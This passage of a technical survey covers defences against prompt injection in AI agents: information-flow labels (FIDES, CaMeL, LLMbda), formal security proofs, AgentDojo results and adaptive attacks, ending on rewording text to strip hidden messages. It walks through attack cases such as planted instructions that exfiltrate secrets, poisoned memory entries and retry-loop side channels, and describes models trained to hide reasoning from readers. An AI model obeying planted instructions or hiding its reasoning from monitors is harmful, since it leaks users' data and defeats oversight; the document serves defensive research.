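A label has two parts. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality part can be "public" or "secret", or it can list the people who may read the data. The user's request normally starts as trusted and public. When a tool returns a result, code around the tool labels it, and different fields can have different labels. An email's sender address might be trusted, because mail servers can authenticate it, while the subject and body are untrusted.

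Anything computed from two sources gets the stricter label on each part. One untrusted source makes the result untrusted. For readers, FIDES keeps only the people who appear on both lists:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A text based on both documents could reveal the contents of either. Reader A is not allowed to see the second document and reader D is not allowed to see the first, so neither may see the combined text.

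Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by members of the FIDES team, applies this rule to an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. If an assistant reads both emails and drafts a reply, the draft's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco without asking. The labels prevent a leak even though nobody has attacked the assistant. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the assistant could send him the reply.

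Labelling is less precise with language models because it is hard to tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything in the context, even if the model used only one sentence of it.

### The check before each tool call

Before a tool runs, the software compares the labels with a policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

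- *Trusted action.* A call with consequences may run only if the planner chose it, and its arguments, on the basis of trusted data.
- *Permitted flow.* A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

The permitted-flow rule limits who can receive which data, but it doesn't stop a planted instruction from triggering an email. The trusted-action rule by itself lets private data leave if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

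Each tool can have its own combination of the two rules. In the team's experiments, sending money required a trusted action, sending an email had to satisfy at least one of the rules, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both. The team also relaxed the trusted-action rule to cover the choice of tool but not the arguments, so a message could contain untrusted text if the decision to send it was trusted. A message containing an untrusted link counted as violating the permitted-flow rule, since links can carry data out.

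A planted instruction can persuade the model to propose a forbidden call, but the model has no say in whether the call runs.

### Hiding only what would change the context

With labels alone, an assistant would be nearly useless after reading its first email. Once the planner has read untrusted text, its context is untrusted, and the software refuses every later call that requires a trusted context. Reading more data can't make the context trusted again, because combining labels never makes them less strict. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves this for its own label-based system. The problem is a form of label creep, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion.

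FIDES avoids this by hiding data in variables, as in the dual-model pattern, but only when reading the data would make the context's label stricter. When a tool result arrives, the software compares each field's label with the context's current label. If the field's label is no stricter, the software shows the planner the field, because reading it doesn't reduce the planner's permissions. Otherwise, the software stores the field in a variable and shows the planner the variable's name.

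FIDES hides only some results from the planner, because hiding all of them would withhold useful information without adding protection. A planner that fetches a list of emails, for example, might see the authenticated senders and the dates, with variable names in place of the subjects and bodies. If the context is already untrusted, hiding more untrusted text adds no protection, so the planner sees that text as long as its confidentiality label is no stricter than the context's.

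The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool by name, ask a quarantined model about it, or read it directly, which gives the context the stricter label. CaMeL's privileged model can't read hidden values. This option lets FIDES attempt tasks that depend on the data's contents, but the planner may read something unnecessarily and then be unable to finish the task.

### One request, three planners

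Costa and colleagues use the example of a request to summarize the top three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack. The emails are untrusted, and the planner may send a message only from a trusted context.

1. *Basic planner.* The emails enter the planner's context, and the planner writes the summary itself. When it proposes the message, its context is untrusted, so the software refuses the call.
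2. *Planner with variables.* The planner receives a variable name in place of the emails. It could forward the emails without reading them, but it can't summarize text it hasn't seen. It opens the variable, its context becomes untrusted, and the software again refuses the call.
3. *Planner with variables and a quarantined model.* The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize the variable and receives the name of a second variable, which holds the summary. It then sends the second variable. Its context contains no untrusted text, so the call runs.

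As in Willison's design, an email could still corrupt the summary. A stricter policy could require the message's text to be trusted too. But a summary of untrusted emails is itself untrusted, so that policy would block the whole task.

### Small answers the planner may read

Now suppose the user asks the assistant to check the three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The next step depends on whether a request exists, but if the planner opens the emails to check, it can no longer create the event.

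FIDES handles this by adding the type of the data to its label. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a yes/no answer to a choice from a fixed list to free text. The planner queries the quarantined model for a yes or no, and constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format during generation, prevents any other reply. A policy can then permit consequential actions after the planner has read an untrusted yes or no, but not after it has read untrusted free text. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar without reading it.

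Accepting the answer is an endorsement, which Costa and colleagues justify by arguing that a single yes or no is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection. An attacker may still cause a wrong answer, as with Willison's fixed categories.

How much this matters depends on what the answer is used to decide, so auditors have to examine each such exception. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. Someone who plants text in the reviews might cause or prevent the booking but can't change the dates, which come from the user.

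### What explicit secrecy covers

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. The property compares any run of the agent with a second case, in which the same recorded steps are applied to stored data that starts with the same public contents but different secrets. The public contents must end up the same in both cases.

As a formula, let d₁ be the stored data at the start of the run, and let g be the combined effect of the run's steps on stored data. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if d₁ and d₂ have identical public contents. Explicit secrecy requires that

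if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

for every d₁, every partial run from it, and every d₂. A step that copies a private file onto a public page fails this test, because a different file would produce a different page.

The function g is the same on both sides, so the definition doesn't account for why the agent took those steps. Suppose an assistant is told to email customers a public price list if a private memo approves a sale. The price list contains nothing from the memo, and sending it has the same public effect whatever the memo says, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. But customers who know the instructions can infer the approval when the email arrives. Noninterference would rule this out, because it compares what the agent would do with each version of the memo.

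Explicit secrecy therefore does not cover what an observer can infer from which tools the agent called and in what order, from timing, or from the length of network messages. The formal model treats the language model as deterministic, so it leaves out random variation in the language model's output.

Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive. In practice, once an agent had called any tool that might read secret data, it could not call any tool that might change something public. For example, an assistant that had looked at one private calendar entry could not then comment on a public web page, even about an unrelated subject. Web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on phones, make the same compromise as FIDES.

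### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. They ran each task with every planted instruction for its environment, using the type of attack that had worked best against GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, as confirmed by manual review, and the percentage of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments.

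| Planner | Successful attacks, rules off | Successful attacks, rules on | GPT-4o tasks, rules off (%) | GPT-4o tasks, rules on (%) | o1 tasks, rules off (%) | o1 tasks, rules on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84.3 | 41.9 | 84.0 | 44.4 |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 | 46.5 | 45.9 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6 | 50.0 | 77.6 | 60.8 |

With the rules on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. With the rules off, its hiding mechanism lowered task completion by 6.3 points with o1 and by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. With o1, full protection lowered completion more, from 84.0 percent for an unprotected basic planner to 60.8 percent for FIDES with its rules on.

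FIDES needed the rules, because without them nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and obeying what it found. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, about as many as the 20 that got past a simpler defence in which the model discards unneeded tools at the start. Costa and colleagues write that every planner allowed practical attacks with the rules off, but they counted none against the planner that could never open its variables. That planner was secure because it read nothing untrusted, which also made many tasks impossible for it.

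AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with the rules on, but the team inspected and reclassified them, which brought the count to zero. Across the planners, the team excluded attempts that the software had blocked but the benchmark still counted, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that only changed the text shown to the user, such as by inserting a recommendation to visit a particular place. An attacker who only wants to mislead the user could therefore still succeed.

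The labels were also more accurate than one could expect in a real deployment. The team marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so every attack came through a field already labeled untrusted. The experiment therefore tests whether the rules work when the labels are correct, but provides little evidence about how often people would label data correctly. The tested version also hid data based only on integrity and didn't use constrained decoding, so it provides no evidence about the graded answers.

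FIDES sometimes completed fewer tasks than the basic planner. On travel tasks with GPT-4o, it completed 41 percent, compared with 73 percent for the basic planner under the same rules. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so the basic planner could read data freely, while FIDES still had to manage its variables. On other tasks, some of FIDES's failures were intentional, such as refusing to schedule a payment based on instructions in an untrusted file.

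One success was partly luck. The user had asked for a password change if any bank transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were untrusted. It judged a large transaction suspicious from the amount alone, and the rules allowed it to change the password because it had read nothing untrusted.

### FIDES in Microsoft's products

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger submits a report that tells the agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. The agent can read the file, but doing so labels the agent's context "private". The tool for posting comments accepts only public contexts, so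 the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

Developers have to label their data sources, and a labelling mistake can undo the protection. According to the May announcement, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, but Microsoft's documentation lists the default for unlabelled results as untrusted and public. The second default is safer against prompt injection. Under either default, though, private data from a source that a developer forgot to label counts as public and can leave through a public tool.

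Labels also depend on judgements about people. Microsoft explains that the GitHub server that supplies data to agents can now label content from private repositories as private and trusted. Labelling this content as trusted treats everyone who can write to a private repository as harmless.

### Planning with fewer approvals

When the rules block a call, an agent can ask a person to approve it, but frequent requests make people careless. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier comparisons overlooked the main benefit of labels. Those comparisons tested FIDES without human help against an unprotected agent, although in practice an unprotected agent often has to ask before every consequential action. The paper proposes two measures: the total number of approvals an agent needs across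 the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each.

The agent Prudentia adds three things to FIDES. Its planner takes the labels and policies into account, so it can avoid plans that the policies would block. It must justify opening a variable and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data once instead of approving later actions one by one, so the user answers one question instead of ten for an email that lists ten tasks.

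With OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals allowed, an ordinary agent completed 24.3 percent of AgentDojo tasks. Adding labels and rules raised this to 35.5 percent, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions the labels showed were safe. FIDES reached 50.1 percent and Prudentia 59.1 percent. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2 percent of tasks with 19.2 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7 percent with 36.8.

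The researchers counted these approvals by counting blocked calls, which they assumed a person would approve. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether fewer questions lead to better answers. Endorsing data also makes each answer matter more. If the user overlooks a planted instruction in the email with ten tasks, the agent can act on it without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar option for releasing private data because whether to release it depends heavily on the situation, which a person can judge better when approving individual calls.

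Kravchenko and colleagues reduce the need for approvals in another way. APPA can start a temporary copy of the agent to read untrusted data. The copy's context becomes untrusted, but the original agent receives only an answer from a fixed set of options and keeps its own label. Before running a tool call, APPA also checks the label the call would produce. Otherwise, a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call could pass a check based only on what the agent had read beforehand. In 1,320 test runs with this protection, no attack succeeded, and APPA completed 64.2 to 91 percent of tasks, depending on the setting.

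### Agents that keep data between requests

*MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. An agent that keeps a memory between runs needs them for longer. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an assistant that retrieves an invoice on Monday and saves its details, including an account number that belongs to an attacker. On Tuesday, the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice they discussed. If the saved number has lost its label, nothing marks it as untrusted.

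SPA stores each result with its label and a description. When a new request arrives, the planner receives the descriptions but not the values, and writes a complete plan. Software checks the labels throughout the plan before running any of it. The check covers implicit flows as well as explicit ones, so if a condition depends on untrusted data, every step inside either branch also counts as untrusted.

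Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into two to five requests. Label checks lowered the attack success rate from 0.4 percent to zero on the original tasks and from 0.3 to 0.2 percent on the divided ones. But they reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on the original tasks and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on the divided ones. Most of the loss came from plans that passed untrusted tool results to tools that required trusted input, as many legitimate tasks must.

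Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so on these figures the label checks hardly seem worthwhile. But most of the attacks tried to redirect the agent immediately, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that they barely tested the danger of values that lie unnoticed in memory. The Tuesday payment needs only a false account number, not a planted instruction, so keeping the planner away from the text would not prevent it.

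### Leaks without planted instructions

An agent can also give away private information when someone asks for it in a misleading way. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that hold other people's private details, such as a health diagnosis, and receive requests from outsiders. Some assistants had detailed instructions to ask for consent before sharing anything. These instructions often failed when a request looked like ordinary shared work, because the model didn't recognise that it was disclosing anything and so never asked for consent.

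The FlowSeal system labels each sensitive record with its owner, using information such as document permissions. Software outside the model's context intercepts every attempt to write or share. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't on an approved list, a separate model compares those records with the proposed output and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This checking model never receives the outsider's conversation.

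FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of sensitive items across the tests. It completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of the alternatives, which all relied on prompts. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES. They describe it as leaving enforcement to the language model, but in FIDES ordinary software enforces the rules.

FlowSeal provably keeps protected information from unapproved recipients unless the checking model wrongly answers "safe". The software guarantees that the check happens, but the measured leak rates are the only evidence of how often the checking model is right.

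## Machine-checked proofs and the leaks they exposed

Labels protect an agent only if the software that tracks them makes no mistakes. If it misses even one route that data can take, a secret can leave without its label. Two papers from 2026 try to rule out such gaps with machine-checked proofs, in which a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the definitions. A reader then has to judge only how well the definitions describe the real system. The work also uncovered leaks in CaMeL and in simplified models of it.

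### A programming language for agents

Garby and colleagues call their language LLMbda, after the lambda calculus, a minimal language that logicians use to study computation. LLMbda adds the operations an agent needs. A program can send a message to a language model, make a temporary copy of the conversation, clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes.

Every value has a label, which in the simplest version is some combination of "untrusted" and "secret". As in FIDES, each result gets the combined label of everything it depends on, so showing the model an untrusted email makes the conversation untrusted. The same label then applies to everything the model writes, including code and whatever that code computes.

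CaMeL and FIDES build the quarantined model into their architecture. In LLMbda, a programmer can create one in a line or two of code by copying the conversation, clearing the copy, asking a question there and then discarding the copy. The answer keeps its untrusted label.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is a form of noninterference. It compares the probabilities of what an observer sees in two cases that differ only in hidden inputs, and it holds for every program in the language, including those that run code written by a model. It does not take into account whether a run finishes, and a run that the interpreter stops for breaking a rule counts as unfinished.

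Let p(q) and r(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees result q in the two cases. Each set may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem guarantees that a third set of probabilities w exists, which also adds up to at most 1, such that

p(q) ≤ w(q) and r(q) ≤ w(q), for every result q.

Suppose a program prints "yes" 50 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent with one secret, and prints each 40 percent of the time with another. The remaining runs never finish. The theorem allows this because w can be 0.5 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", a total of 0.9, which is less than 1. The two cases might look identical if more runs finished. Now suppose every run finishes, and the program prints "yes" 60 percent of the time with one secret and 40 percent with the other. The theorem rules this out because w would have to be at least 0.6 for each answer, a total of at least 1.2.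 If a program always finishes, both secrets must give the same probabilities.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues defined a second way of running programs, which skips any computation as soon as the computation's label goes beyond what the observer may see and substitutes an empty value. This version never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities in both cases. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real program does, so its probabilities can serve as w.

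The proof and the interpreter are both written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The theorem therefore applies to the software that runs the agent, not just to a description of it. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the model's replies depend only on the conversation, and it does not cover the network connection to the model.

### Two leaks in CaMeL's tracking

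The first leak is a version of Denning's one-line program from 1976, in which a variable reveals a secret by staying the same. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL blocks an email if a secret directly decides whether to send it. But CaMeL tracks only the steps that run, so when a secret decides whether to change a variable, CaMeL makes the variable's label stricter only if the change happens. If the program takes the other branch, the unchanged variable still reveals the secret, but its label remains public.

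LLMbda handles the corresponding case by stopping the program when a secret condition would change a public conversation. This also stops some harmless runs, and stopping can reveal up to 1 bit. The theorem permits this leak because it does not cover whether a run finishes.

The second leak can release such a bit repeatedly. If a plan fails, CaMeL has its privileged model write another one. The interpreter tracks labels inside each attempt, but the loop around the attempts is ordinary Python and has no labels. Whether a policy refused an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal 1 bit. Most information-flow systems accept a leak of that size, but the loop can repeat it until the whole secret is out. Twenty attempts would be enough for a six-digit code. CaMeL censors what passes between attempts to limit the leak, but this has no formal guarantee.

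According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers had demonstrated two side channels in their own system and concluded that it was vulnerable to side-channel attacks. Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal these leaks because they mostly check whether the agent carried out a planted instruction.

Garby and colleagues avoided the second leak by putting their agent's retry loop inside the language. But if a plan read an untrusted file and then failed, the error would make the conversation and every later plan untrusted. Their agent, Randori, therefore does practice runs first, in which the tool for sending money does nothing and the tool for reading files returns a placeholder. Once the code runs without errors, the model writes a final version, which is the first to access the real account.

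### Exceptions that an auditor can find

Garby and colleagues also object to how FIDES handles exceptions, such as letting small answers from untrusted text pass a policy and ignoring secrets that influence only the agent's choice of actions. They think each exception is defensible, but complain that someone reviewing a particular run can't tell whether a value passed by design or because it leaked.

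In LLMbda, a program must use the command `endorse` to treat untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem guarantees that endorsing data never weakens the protection of secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The command also has no effect in code that runs because of untrusted data, since its result is labeled at least as untrusted as the surrounding code. That restriction fails if an earlier endorsement has made the attacker's data count as trusted. Garby and colleagues describe a stricter command that marks whatever it endorses and cannot endorse the same data again.

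An explicit command is easier for an auditor to find, but the auditor still has to decide whether each use is justified. That decision is harder in Randori because a language model writes the `endorse` commands as part of each plan. The model writes them before the agent reads anything untrusted, but Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an overly permissive planner from endorsing freely.

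### Results on banking tasks

The team tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each with nine different attacks. They ran every combination three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. They also ran each task three times without an attack, and reran CaMeL with two of the models. The table shows how many of the 48 runs without an attack succeeded.

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
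|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | – | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | – | 18 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, although with only 16 tasks the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. Switching the checks on roughly halved CaMeL's score. This comparison favors Randori, because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and less strictly. Strict policies seem to reduce task completion in other systems too. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a Haskell system that completed 15 of 21 workplace chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

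The two successful attacks were on the same task, with GPT-5.2. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. Randori's plan endorsed the file's contents because the request required it. CaMeL's designers recorded the same failure in their own tests and considered it outside CaMeL's scope. Labels can show that the payment details came from an untrusted file, but the user had told the agent to rely on that file.

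These results are weak evidence of what the proof adds. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would not normally call, so fixing the plan in advance was usually enough. Even with CaMeL's policy checks off, only 5 attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs. A perfect score on the other 47 combinations is still consistent with a true failure rate above 7 percent.

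### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference is too strict for an assistant whose job includes telling outsiders something private. Brijesh Dongol proposes a more permissive test in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. The test compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor (the software that allows or refuses each tool call). The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

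In one example, Alice authorises her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker sends an email that doesn't ask for a meeting but instructs the assistant to send the calendar, and the model obeys. Noninterference would reject this assistant even if it never obeyed such an instruction, because outsiders can learn about the calendar. Relative security accepts it, because the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. If the assistant also has access to a private reset code and a planted instruction makes it send that too, relative security rejects it, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

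In simplified form, let O(s, a) be what the attacker sees when the real agent holds secret s and reads the attacker's text a, and let R(s, a) be the same for the reference agent. Relative security requires, for every two secrets s₁ and s₂, that

if O(s₁, a) ≠ O(s₂, a) for some text a, then R(s₁, b) ≠ R(s₂, b) for some text b.

Because the texts a and b can differ, a genuine meeting request can make the leak from a planted instruction permissible. The assistant's normal behaviour sets the limit on what it may release, so nobody has to write a policy for this.

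Dongol points out an awkward consequence of the definition. Suppose an assistant tells outsiders only whether a guess at a secret is correct. For any two secrets, some guess tells them apart, so the definition counts a planted instruction that reveals the entire secret as no worse than the normal behaviour, although one guess reveals at most 1 bit. Dongol also defines a stricter version, in which the reference agent's text b can't depend on the secrets, and the assistant fails it.

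Relative security also takes no account of usefulness. A monitor that refuses every call passes, because the reference agent can't do anything either.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule that withdraws certain tools when an agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol gives the example of an agent that looks up Alice's account number and then summarizes an email for her. If the agent could still fetch web pages after reading the email, an instruction planted in the email could make it send the account number in a web address. With a fence, the agent loses the fetching tool when it reads the email, and the monitor refuses any attempt to fetch a page after that.

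The fence theorem covers every possible plan and anything the attacker might write. Its assumptions are these:

- *The plan.* A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a trusted interpreter runs it, so the model can't skip or change a step.
- *The fence.* The monitor withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives those tools back.
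- *The model.* Each time the model obeys a planted instruction, it makes a single call. When it obeys follows a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses.
- *The monitor.* Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, one at a time, and the text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read.
- *The attacker's view.* The attacker sees the contents and order of certain calls, but not their timing, the refused calls, the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
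- *The inputs.* The attacker can't write to trusted sources. A tool reports only whether the monitor allowed a call, and any data has to arrive through a separate read.
- *The sessions.* Starting a new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted text.
- *The length of the run.* The run eventually ends. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model doesn't obey planted instructions forever.

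The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent follows its plan, the reference agent takes the same step. When the model obeys a planted instruction, the monitor silently refuses the call while the reference agent waits. The attacker therefore sees the same calls in the same order in both runs. Both agents read the same text, so the theorem also holds under the stricter definition.

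Some of these assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Dongol models a reported attack in which ChatGPT stored a planted instruction in its long-term memory and acted on it in later conversations. This attack violates the assumption about new sessions. The guarantee holds again if the monitor treats the memory as untrusted text, but the fence then withdraws tools every time the agent loads its memory. The danger in Girrens and Wang's example of the saved invoice also came from data that remained after the request ended.

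What the attacker can observe matters just as much. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact text of each message before it goes out. This is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, but not against one who also measures their timing. A planted instruction can make the model try to send a secret, which the monitor allows only if the secret matches the approved text. The message then goes out slightly early, so the attacker learns whether the two match. The fence theorem can also miss a leak through the number of messages, because it compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number between reads.

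Fences limit what an agent can do. An assistant that must read an email and then reply to it can't do so if the fence has removed its sending tool. Removing the tool later would be unsafe, because the model could obey a planted instruction before then.

### Verdicts on two-model agents

Dongol tested the definition on 25 small agents, including some that follow the dual-model pattern. In these, a quarantined model with access to the user's private notes answers an attacker's email as a step in the plan. The fence theorem does not apply because a planted instruction corrupts the model's answer without adding a call.

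| Design | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No tags on data | Leaks | The quarantined model can copy the notes into a reply that the plan sends |
| Tags on data | Secure, whatever the quarantined model does | The monitor refuses any reply computed from the notes |
| Tags on data, and the attacker sees refused requests in full | Leaks | A refused request contains the reply |
| Tags on data, and the plan chooses between two public messages | Leaks | The choice of message can depend on the notes |

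The secure version is not very useful because it also refuses honest replies. No message ever reaches the attacker, so in this case relative security amounts to noninterference. It is safe to show the attacker which tool the monitor refused, but not the whole request.

In the last design, both messages pass the tag check because they are public, but an attacker can learn something about the notes by seeing which one arrives. This agent satisfies explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES enforces. Dongol modeled CaMeL's normal mode but not its strict mode, which tags values with the conditions that led to them and should prevent this leak. The leak that Garby and colleagues found suggests that tracking conditions is still not enough if it ignores the branch that the program did not take.

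*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends Dongol's framework beyond secrecy. The untagged two-model design still fails the secrecy test, but it passes the paper's integrity test, which fits Willison's original aim of keeping planted text away from the tools.

### What the proofs leave out

Dongol's proofs run to about 31,600 lines and were written with the help of the AI models Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The proof checker Isabelle verified them, so a mistake in the reasoning is unlikely. The greater risk is that a real system doesn't match the definitions, which people still had to check by hand.

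Dongol lists what the definitions exclude. They don't cover attacks that make an agent do damage without leaking anything, so an assistant that obeyed an instruction to delete the mailbox could still count as relatively secure. They also leave out side channels, limits on how much information leaks, mistakes by the planner, attacks that corrupt the choice of tools, and systems with several agents, such as the three CaMeL agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked. They exclude attacker-controlled search engines because the replies depend on the query.

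The largest exclusion is agents whose model chooses each call after seeing the previous result. They have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. Most ordinary agents work this way, and so does FIDES.

LLMbda's theorem covers a wider range of agents because a program in the language can let a model decide what to do next. But it treats all data sources as part of the program. Garby and colleagues also rely on developers to label those sources correctly, as FIDES does, and to put a check on every sensitive tool.

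### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Proofs like Dongol's assume a worst-case model. One common defence marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions inside the marks. Dongol proves that this defence leaks for every possible marking, because a worst-case model can ignore the marks. A real model may follow that instruction most of the time, and only tests can measure how often. Proofs can also help developers write tests. When Dongol shows that a design leaks, the disproof includes a pair of secrets, a text from the attacker, and the observation that distinguishes the secrets, which a developer can turn into a test.

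Narisetty and colleagues' warning about testing with fixed sets of attacks applies to FIDES and similar systems as well as CaMeL, because an adaptive attacker studies the defence before choosing an attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that allowed few attacks from a fixed set allowed up to 50 percent of adaptive attacks. The 50 percent figure comes from 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so it overstates the difference, but other researchers have found the same pattern.

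Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test on Progent, a defence that restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software reliably checks each call against a list of rules, but *Progent* (2025) describes how a language model can write those rules for each request and update them as the agent works. That model reads untrusted text, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that text planted in a tool's result might lead it to loosen the rules.

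The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. The team repeated the test three times and averaged the results.

| Measure | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (%) | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Tasks completed under attack (%) | 45.2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

Progent withstood the attacks, and its designers had reported similar success rates, roughly 0.5 to 4.2 percent, for their own adaptive attacks. But the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, which suggests that it was not a strong attack. Narisetty and colleagues think their changes to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three environments, no attack worked even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the other two. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per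 task. The team works for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools based on this kind of defence, but it presents the result as a single small data point that doesn't settle the question.

*AutoDojo* (2026) compares more defences by generating new attacks against each. The new attacks succeeded at a meaningful rate against most defences that had stopped the fixed attack. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, though it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Rewording an attack doesn't help against a system that tracks where data came from, provided its policies are correct.

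By contrast, *INFUSE* (2026) tested five models, with 200 cases for each combination, and found no clear reduction in successful attacks from either Progent or a CaMeL-style control. Progent also cut task completion by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models for which the benchmark recorded it. The researchers adapted both defences to their own setting and caution that the results may not apply to other versions. Similarly, when a developer rebuilds a defence for a new product, a proof or good test score for the original doesn't carry over if the new version tracks less of the information flow.

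## Rewriting text to remove hidden messages

Labels and monitors control where a text may go. Another defence is to have a second model reword what the first model writes and pass on only the reworded version. The next reader may be the first model itself, at a later stage of its work. The rewording should scramble any message hidden in the original wording. Researchers developed this defence mainly for the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and later tried it on text that one model produces to train another.

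### How written reasoning could carry a message

The experiments with sub-questions tested whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, studied a different failure, in which the answer depends on information in the text that a human reader can't see. A sentence usually has many equally good wordings, so a model could use its choice of wording to store an intermediate result for later use. This is encoded reasoning, a form of steganography, which means hiding messages in text that looks innocent.

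*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes encoded reasoning from two other problems. In post-hoc reasoning, the model settles on its answer before the chain of thought or early in it, then writes a justification. In internalised reasoning, the model works out the answer internally, without expressing that work in the text. Rewording the text fixes neither problem, because neither depends on a message hidden in the wording.

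Training could encourage encoded reasoning without anyone intending it. Roger and Greenblatt point out that developers reward correct answers and may also penalize reasoning that is too long or that raters dislike. A model under both pressures benefits from keeping a useful step but hiding it. A similar incentive led jointly trained concept networks to leak information. Roger and Greenblatt also mention CycleGAN, an image system that learned to convert pictures from one type to another and back. It hid details in the converted picture that helped it reconstruct the original.

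Language models in 2023 showed no sign of hiding reasoning in their wording, as rephrasing their reasoning made little difference to their answers on maths and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt therefore taught the behaviour to GPT-3.5-Turbo, using 2,000 examples in which the assistant agreed with the user's politics. The user's biography gave only an indirect clue, such as having liked the president elected when they were a certain age, so the model needed an intermediate step to infer the user's politics. Models that answered directly agreed with the user 54 percent of the time, while models that concealed the step in their wording agreed 80 percent of the time. Randomly chosen wording gave no advantage. Even with this training, two of the six runs failed to produce a model that used the code accurately.

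### What a rewriter keeps and what it may change

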